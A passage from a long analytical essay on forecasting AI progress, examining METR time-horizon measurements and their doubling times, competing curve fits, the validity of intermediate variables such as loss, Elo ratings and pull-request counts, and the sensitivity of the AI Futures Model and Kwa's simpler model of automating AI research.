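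The effect on the apparent trend is even larger. Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours less than five months earlier, 11.3 hours looks like a plateau, while 270 hours would mean the figure had doubled about once a month. Discarding the disputed attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Using this background knowledge is sensible, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result isn't independent evidence for the trend.

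Part of the problem is that the suite has too few long tasks to test the newest models. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, was the first to reach that range.

### Doubling times

If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but this doesn't change the doubling time, because every point on a logarithmic scale moves by the same distance and the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

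That protection fails if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical professional, and horizons have grown faster than the series shows.

The difficulty of a task for AI may also rise unevenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated this relation and found that it is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

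The best models crossed the flat stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from December 2024. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore come from how the horizon is measured. That can't explain the growth after o1, when the horizon still doubled about every 3.4 months, reaching 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

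The period an analyst fits makes a larger difference. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it gave doubling times for three periods under both the old and new suites.

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite | Time from 12 to 2,000 hours at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 4.0 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.6 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.8 years |

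The first row, which covers the whole period since 2019, is not a full comparison because METR combined new estimates with old ones for the earliest models. The doubling times fell in the other rows because the new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more. The March correction came later and lowered recent horizons more than early ones, so it should lengthen the shorter doubling times somewhat.

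A straight-line trend can therefore give different forecasts, depending on the doubling time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her estimate to 24 in case growth had sped up. With a doubling time of 89 days, the same starting point of 5 hours for Opus 4.5 would have given more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too low.

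Forecasting from this series also requires judging whether the recent rate will last. *METR Time Horizons* interprets the series as having a break in 2024, with growth of about 3 times a year before it and about 10 times a year since. It still forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable share of computing spending and can no longer grow so quickly from a small base.

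### Four trajectories through the same points

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 results, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It borrows a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, with AI models as the students and tasks as the questions. METR's own method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the reanalysis allows their difficulty to differ.

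The analyst then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic curve bends upwards and gives superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The power law can bend either way, but it bent upwards when fitted to these data. The saturating curve levels off.

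All four models fit the data about equally well. The table gives the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% credible intervals. The AI Futures Project has associated the 125-year threshold with an automated coder.

| Shape of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
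| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months at the nearer threshold and by 31 months at the further one. At 2,000 working hours a year, 125 years is 250,000 hours, more than 8,000 times the length of any task in the suite. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve shape were correct, so none includes the chance that the horizon never reaches the threshold. The analyst adds that the intervals are also too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

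The analyst compared the curve shapes by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, which protects against curves that follow the noise too closely. But nearly all the omitted results lie between results used in the fit, so the test mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps, not how well it forecasts. The analyst also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a definite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the analyst's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

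METR staff replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. They guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best. The analyst refitted all four shapes to the longer record and again found little difference in fit. That record also has a kink around 2024, which none of the smooth curves fits well. The additional history helps only if the same process produced all of it, and the kink is a reason to doubt that it did.

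The same exchange included a dispute about the 80% horizon. The analyst had claimed that METR overstated it about tenfold because METR considered only tasks of typical difficulty for their length. METR staff replied that their curve uses the results of all tasks, hard and easy, and the analyst withdrew that description of the method. The two sides still disagreed about the number. For what was probably Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR also used the random-task definition in a separate Bayesian model and got about twice METR's figures.

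With straight-line growth, switching between the two definitions moves the date for a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. This 20-month shift is twice as large as the shift in the 50% date from changing the shape of the curve.

### Has growth already passed its turning point?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve (a sigmoid) over time to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid in its original paper, but with an inflection point far in the future.

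Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which helps to explain the difference. They also squared the errors, so large misses dominate the fit, as they did in the Kotz regression. A 10% error on a 170-minute horizon counts about 72 times as much as predicting 4 minutes for a 2-minute horizon, so the few most recent models determine almost the whole curve. METR fitted its exponential trend by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives an error of a factor of 2 the same weight at any length.

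The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error and the sigmoid has more parameters. METR objects that when a logistic curve is fitted to growth that has not yet slowed, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings, as the first table in this section shows. This objection is a reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that growth has no ceiling.

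Later measurements are strong evidence against the simple sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and METR's horizons for leading models around June 2025 were between 90 and 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same increase would put the ceiling at about five or six hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours, and METR estimates at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. The low adjusted figures for Opus 4.6 could still fit under the higher ceiling, but the Mythos result is much harder to reconcile with it.

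Ge and colleagues offered a second model that these results do not refute. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic capabilities and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The first sigmoid passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. When one technology levels off while another takes off, their product can look exponential for years, but progress then stops unless a new breakthrough arrives. This model stays close to METR's exponential curve until about July 2026, then levels off. Ge and colleagues presented it as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast to rely on, and proposed judging both models by later data.

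Some of those data arrived in November 2026, when METR published new tests of public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. This is evidence against a plateau in 2026, but not yet a strong test of the two-sigmoid model, because its forecast had diverged from METR's only a few months earlier.

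METR also studied internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that test scores, including those of three unreleased models, were one of the main pieces of evidence, and that the estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure. Those scores are not time horizons, but the estimated acceleration after October 2025 is the opposite of the slowdown we would expect after an inflection in June 2025.

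*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. That reading no longer works when unreleased models are included. Even then, after a single year, one lasting increase in the rate of progress would look much like a rate that keeps rising. In the first case, the horizon would grow exponentially again with a shorter doubling time, while in the second it would grow superexponentially.

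## Whether the quantity passed between stages means what the next model assumes

A forecaster who uses METR's time horizons to predict how much faster AI will make research could be badly wrong even if the horizons were exact and everyone agreed on the curve to draw through them. This is because a time horizon measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, not the amount of work it saves.

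A linking variable is **valid** for the next stage if it carries everything about the upstream stage that affects the next stage's output. Let x be the linking variable, y the output of the next stage, and u anything else a forecaster could know about the upstream stage. Then x is valid if

P(y | x, u) = P(y | x)

The linking variable x must meet two conditions. A forecaster who already knows x would not change the forecast of y after learning u, and the relation between x and y stays the same from the period in which modellers fitted it to the period they forecast. Hardly any linking variable meets both conditions exactly, so in practice modellers need to know how much y can differ between cases with the same x.

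An invalid linking variable is a different fault from a measurement error or a wrong equation downstream. The two growing seasons in the discussion of crop models both average 24 °C, but one includes a week at 36 °C. If the thermometers show an average of 25 °C, that is a measurement error, and better thermometers will fix it. If a crop model uses the right temperature for each day but underestimates heat damage, its equation is wrong, and field trials can correct it. But a model that receives only the seasonal average will predict the same yield for both seasons, however accurate the thermometers or the equation, because its input is 24 °C in both cases.

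### From computing power to test scores

AI developers can predict the loss of a larger training run fairly well. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but most users of a forecast want to know what the model will be able to do. A common method therefore predicts loss from compute, then benchmark accuracy from loss.

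Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how the link between score and compute weakens on multiple-choice tests. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, from five families, on twelve benchmarks. Scoring starts with the probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The next step divides this by the total probability of the options on offer. The model gets the mark if the correct option has the highest share.

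On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Normalizing the probability across the available options reduced that share to 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

Accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 3%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.5% to 4%. The log-probability of the correct answer has improved, but the model now gets the question wrong. These results are for single questions and for models that were small even in 2024. Averaging over a whole benchmark removes much of the noise.

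Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether whole-benchmark scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve as loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. In the others, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise or no trend.

Lourie and his co-authors also found that the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. They compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better for a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models looked better when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages.

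The reversal is a failure of validity, because models with the same loss got different scores depending on their training text. A sudden jump in scores is mainly a problem for the downstream equation. Two models with the same loss may well get the same score, but a curve fitted before the jump won't predict scores after it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, design and even tokenizer, as long as the training text stays the same. Loss therefore seems to be a reasonable linking variable for models trained on the same data, but a risky one when the data differ.

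The 39% comes from one study's choice of tasks and models, so it is not a general rate of failure. Those choices affect the results. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular trend in that study but a clean one in another study, which used a different number of answer choices and also differed in other settings.

### When a middle step helps

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for leaving out the loss. Working at Apple, they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

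−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored zero. They fitted direct and two-step methods to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Method | Average relative error on larger models | Fit to smaller models (R², where 1 is perfect) |
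|---|---|---|
| Direct, equation above | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| Direct, curve with one bend | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% | 0.943 |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 6.4% | 0.974 |

Krajewski and colleagues blame errors that compound from one step to the next, as described by the slope rule. Suppose accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points for each 0.01 of extra loss at the steepest part of the S-curve. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss then becomes an error of 5 points in the predicted accuracy.

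According to the paper, the two-step methods often fitted the smaller models better, which would make their failure on the larger ones more striking. On average, though, the two-step methods fitted worse, so part of the gap may come from the choice of curves and not from the extra step. The comparison seems to cover only some of the study's twelve benchmarks, because the direct equation's average error across all twelve was 4.7%.

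Direct prediction also has a validity problem. It relies on compute alone, so its equation holds only for one mixture of training text and one way of training. When the Apple researchers trained models only on C4, which contains little code or mathematics, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics tests.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found that a middle step reduced the error in most of their tests. They used 38 models from a public leaderboard, fitted each method to the older models, and predicted the scores of the best newer ones on six benchmarks. They repeated this three times, adding more recent models to the fit each time. Each forecast started from either training compute or release date.

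One of the two middle variables was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. The other was PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Middle variable | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
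| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The middle step reduced the error in three cases and raised it sharply in the fourth. The forecaster calculates a future model's predicted Elo rating from its release date, so the rating adds no information about the model beyond the date. It can only help the forecaster make better use of past data. The one-step methods fitted their curve only to the few leading models, while the two-step methods fitted the curve from Elo or PC-1 to benchmark score on all the available models. PC-1 also averages out some of the noise in single benchmarks.

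A measured middle variable does add information. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from models' actual Elo ratings, the error was 8.0 points, compared with 10.2 when they predicted from compute. These errors cover all models, not just the leading ones, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. But they suggest that the step from compute to Elo was the less reliable step in the chain. One likely reason is that people's preferences depend heavily on fine-tuning after the main training run, which the compute figure leaves out.

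The Apple and leaderboard results are compatible. Apple's models shared one recipe, so compute predicted their scores closely and a middle step mostly added error. The leaderboard models came from developers with different data and methods, and for them a summary of general ability was useful. However, the ranking of methods in the leaderboard test is uncertain because there were few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months.

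Elo ratings also become less valid over longer periods, because a rating describes a model only relative to the others in the pool. The same rating can mean something different once stronger models have joined. Benchmark scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on the software around the model as well as on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, while the best public system using the same model fixed 62%. A forecast of a model's score therefore has to specify which of these setups it covers.

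### What a time horizon leaves out

The next step, from benchmarks to useful work, is harder to test. In January 2026 one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon paper published a note at METR on the limits of the measure. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a system works alone for 12 hours, because AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people. It also does not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours.

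Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are serious or hard to detect. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, so by the formula from the previous section its 98% horizon would be 12 hours × (1/0.98 − 1)^(1/0.6), or about one minute. That number is only illustrative, since METR has too few tasks to know the shape of the curve at such high success rates. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

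The time a system saves also depends on how long people spend instructing it and checking its work. Suppose two systems both have an 8-hour horizon, and a researcher gives each of them a task that would take her 8 hours. If the system fails, she does the task herself, so

expected hours = instructing and checking + 0.5 × 8

One system's failures are obvious, so instructing and checking take 1 hour and the expected total is 5 hours. The other's failures are subtle, so instructing and checking take 5 hours and the expected total is 9, an hour more than if she had worked alone. An equation that uses only the time horizon can't produce both totals.

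For the same reason, doubling the horizon need not double the amount of automation. A system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. To convert horizons into a research speed-up, METR would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. The note suggests collecting this data from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.

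A horizon measured on software tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. The note's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 making coffee in the real world is only about 2 minutes. An economic model that uses a software horizon as its measure of AI capability assumes that these differences don't matter or will soon disappear.

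Even within software, the length of a task does not always predict whether AI can do it. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between the success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes. The METR author does not know why. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and well defined, while much real work requires knowledge of a particular codebase or of what colleagues want. Automatic grading adds another bias, because developers can train models on any kind of task that a computer can grade.

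The author still defends using time horizons to estimate how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. This requires much weaker assumptions about the measure, because an error that is the same for every system doesn't change the growth rate, though it would still distort an estimate of hours saved.

### From lines of code to released software

In software development, real output is observable at several stages. Programmers save related changes as a commit, then submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. Eventually, the programmers publish a numbered release.

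*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. It estimated the effect of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
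|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, then

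growth factor at the next stage = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% of extra input from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. For illustration, if θ is 0.5, tripling the code raises the next stage's output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The effect could be larger in practice, because developers can move time saved writing code to reviewing it.

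Two tools that increase the amount of code equally can have different effects on releases, depending on where they enter the process. In the model, a tool that only speeds up typing leaves every later stage to people, while an agent that also prepares pull requests removes some of the later work. A forecaster who knows only the amount of code cannot tell these tools apart. A weak response would not by itself make lines of code an invalid linking variable, because if 17 times as much code always meant 1.3 times as many releases, a forecaster could put that relationship into the equation.

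The stage after release is use. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online stores. The number has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new applications in their first three months has not grown in any of the four stores. Either the additional applications are poor or users need time to find them, and the data cannot show which.

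The study was not randomised, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. To limit this bias, the researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Before adoption, the two groups' activity showed no difference in trend. The researchers also repeated the method on coding tools without AI, as a check. This evidence makes a large increase in coding activity credible, but not its exact size.

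The fall from commits to releases is probably more reliable than either number alone, because a bias towards busy periods should inflate both. But the fall doesn't measure lost value, because a release can contain more than it used to. The study also has little direct information about quality and leaves out most software that companies write for internal use.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of 160,097 developers, estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a very poor proxy for the amount of extra code, and a worse one for the amount of extra useful software.

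### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

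Not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and removed company-wide trends by using coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a comparison. They mainly estimate an increase of 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience, because they treat much of the growth in early 2026 as a general trend over time. That is plausible, but the range of possible effects is still wide. Developers also chose how heavily to use the tools, rather than being assigned them at random.

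Setting a target for a number can also change what the number means. Engineers can raise their pull request count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that developers were producing more code, but it doesn't show how valuable the code was.

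The review behind each merged pull request changed more. The number of pull requests submitted across the company rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. A merged pull request in 2026 therefore did not represent the same thing as one in early 2025, although the company counted both the same way. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses many defects and maintenance problems.

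An economic forecaster who treated the doubling of pull requests as a doubling of output would also miss the rise in AI spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, encouraged experiments and made skill with AI a priority, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could not be distinguished from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, so age may not be the whole cause. But the difference fits METR's warning that AI may do worse on work that depends on knowing an existing codebase than on the self-contained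 tasks in its benchmark.

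## How one assumption can move an AI forecast by decades

A time horizon may be a poor guide to the work that an AI system saves, but it is the linking variable in one of the most closely studied forecasts of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. The same group published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent that year. The model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing one of them could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049.

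The model applies that parameter repeatedly, which gives it high **leverage**, meaning that a small change in the parameter causes a large change in the conclusion. If a forecaster overstates a factor by 10%, a product that contains it once will be 10% too high, but a product that contains it 14 times will be about 3.8 times its correct value.

### From computing power to an automated coder

The model starts with projections of the leading company's computing power and research staff. Researchers use part of the computing power for experiments, and their work makes AI software more efficient, though each gain takes more research than the last. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute.

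The next stage relates effective compute to the 80% time horizon. The forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts it into a required level of effective compute. An **automated coder** is an AI that could replace the company's whole coding staff and, working alone, be as productive as the human coders would be without AI.

As effective compute grows towards that level, the share of coding that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve has a ceiling of 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa finds the choice of 105% somewhat arbitrary. As AI does more of the coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, which raises AI's share further. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. Later stages cover AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and lead to an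 AI that can also replace the researchers.

In this chain, the time horizon determines how much effective compute an automated coder needs and has no direct effect on the pace of research. A higher requirement delays the forecast date in two ways. The company takes longer to meet it at any given pace, and AI tends to automate less coding in the meantime, which slows the pace itself.

### Fourteen doublings

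Suppose the horizon is now 12 hours, the next doubling takes 4 months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

months = 4 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

or simply 4 × n if r is 1. At 2,000 working hours a year, a month of work is 3.8 doublings away and 125 years of work is 14.35 doublings away.

| r | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a 125-year horizon |
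|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 31 |
| 1 | 15 | 57 |
| 1.1 | 17 | 117 |

The fastest and slowest cases reach the nearer threshold 4 months apart and the further one 86 months apart. The fourteenth doubling of the horizon takes about one month if r is 0.9 and almost 14 months if r is 1.1. Measurements of today's systems can barely distinguish the three cases, for the same reason that several curves fit METR's data equally well.

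The value of r also changes how much the other inputs matter. If the current horizon is really 6 hours and the next doubling still takes 4 months, the 125-year date moves by about 1 month when r is 0.9, 4 months when r is 1 and 16 months when r is 1.1. The required horizon has a similar effect, and forecasters in the group have estimated it at anywhere from 1.5 months to 125 years.

In the AI Futures Model, the factor applies to effective compute instead of calendar time. The first doubling takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the second takes d times that number, and so on. If effective compute grew at a constant rate, d would work like r. But the supply of chips, money and researchers may grow more slowly later. If the growth rate halves after three years, the times in the last column become 31, 79 and 198 months, because the fastest case finishes before the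 slowdown begins and the slowest spends most of its time in it. AI's contribution to research speeds up growth, and it helps most in the fast cases. Both effects widen the gap between early and late dates.

The AI Futures Project reports that when its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, switched from superexponential to exponential growth and kept his other parameters, his forecast for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With exponential growth and the recent, faster doubling time of about 4 months, the forecast was 2030. He wasn't sure he should keep the other parameters unchanged, because someone who expects exponential growth may also interpret long horizons differently and choose another threshold for an automated coder.

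### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. He prefers to estimate directly how much AI speeds up research, which forecasters call **uplift**. His model leaves out the time horizon and has two equations:

growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks.

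The first equation describes research. If AI does 99% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1%, so each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. Kwa assumes that the automated tasks never delay the others. The exponent α determines how much the extra labour helps. If α is 0.2, 100 times the labour multiplies research output by only 100^0.2, or about 2.5. The exponent ζ determines how much extra compute helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once software has become ten times as efficient, keeping it improving at the same percentage rate requires twice the research output if β is 0.3 and ten times the output if β is 1.

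The second equation converts effective compute into automation, and v determines how steeply the automated share rises. Raising that share from 50% to 99% takes a 99^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the increase could be anywhere from about 1,000-fold to about 240 million-fold.

| Assumption | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
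| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| α as a share of α + ζ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slows from 2 times a year in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around, and he spent about 15 hours on the exercise. He deliberately made three cautious assumptions: the horizon doesn't grow superexponentially, AI never automates 100% of the work, and more progress on one task can't make up for less on another. He also assumes that unlimited compute can produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which makes progress faster than in the AI Futures Model.

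Kwa's median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in his introduction and mid-2032 in his results. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high in most runs. When he varied one parameter at a time and sampled the rest, high values of β and 1/v delayed the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Even the share of labour in research mattered little, because both labour and compute grow quickly in the model. He could not test the model on earlier years because AI automated very little research before 2025.

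Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications", but he also criticises the model as extremely sensitive. These claims can both be true because they concern different changes. Replacing the time-horizon stage with direct guesses about automation leaves the central date in the early 2030s, while keeping that stage and varying its growth factor moves the date by two decades.

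The agreement between the central dates only modestly supports either model. Kwa's milestone is 99% automation of all AI research and development, while an automated coder does only the coding. He also copied the later path of compute from the AI Futures Model, so the two models are not independent. The uncertainty about very long tasks also remains, as uncertainty about v. His case for the simpler model is that researchers can measure uplift in today's companies but not a horizon of several years.

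### Will it happen before 2036?

Kwa also claims that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His evidence is that the median date reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and that a β of 0.9 still gives 2034. He infers that a later date would require high values of both 1/v and β.

His figures don't support that inference, because a value of 1/v above 3.6 is enough by itself and his range extends to 4.2. He samples 1/v from a triangular distribution. If its peak is in the middle of the range, about 10% of runs have a value above 3.6, and at least half of those reach 99% automation in 2036 or later. Kwa mentions that his colleague David Rein would start the range at 2.1, which would raise the share of runs above 3.6 to about 16%.

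The AI Futures Model also allows much later dates. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, a tenth of the runs don't reach an automated coder until 2062 or later. Kwa's own forecast assumes slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, which is part of his definition of progress hitting a wall, so saying that those runs hit a wall wouldn't be enough to set them aside. The rest of his definition is a lack of new designs and of new ways to spend money usefully, and neither model can estimate how likely that is. The claim is therefore reasonable about median forecasts but too strong about when superhuman AI researchers will arrive.

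### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

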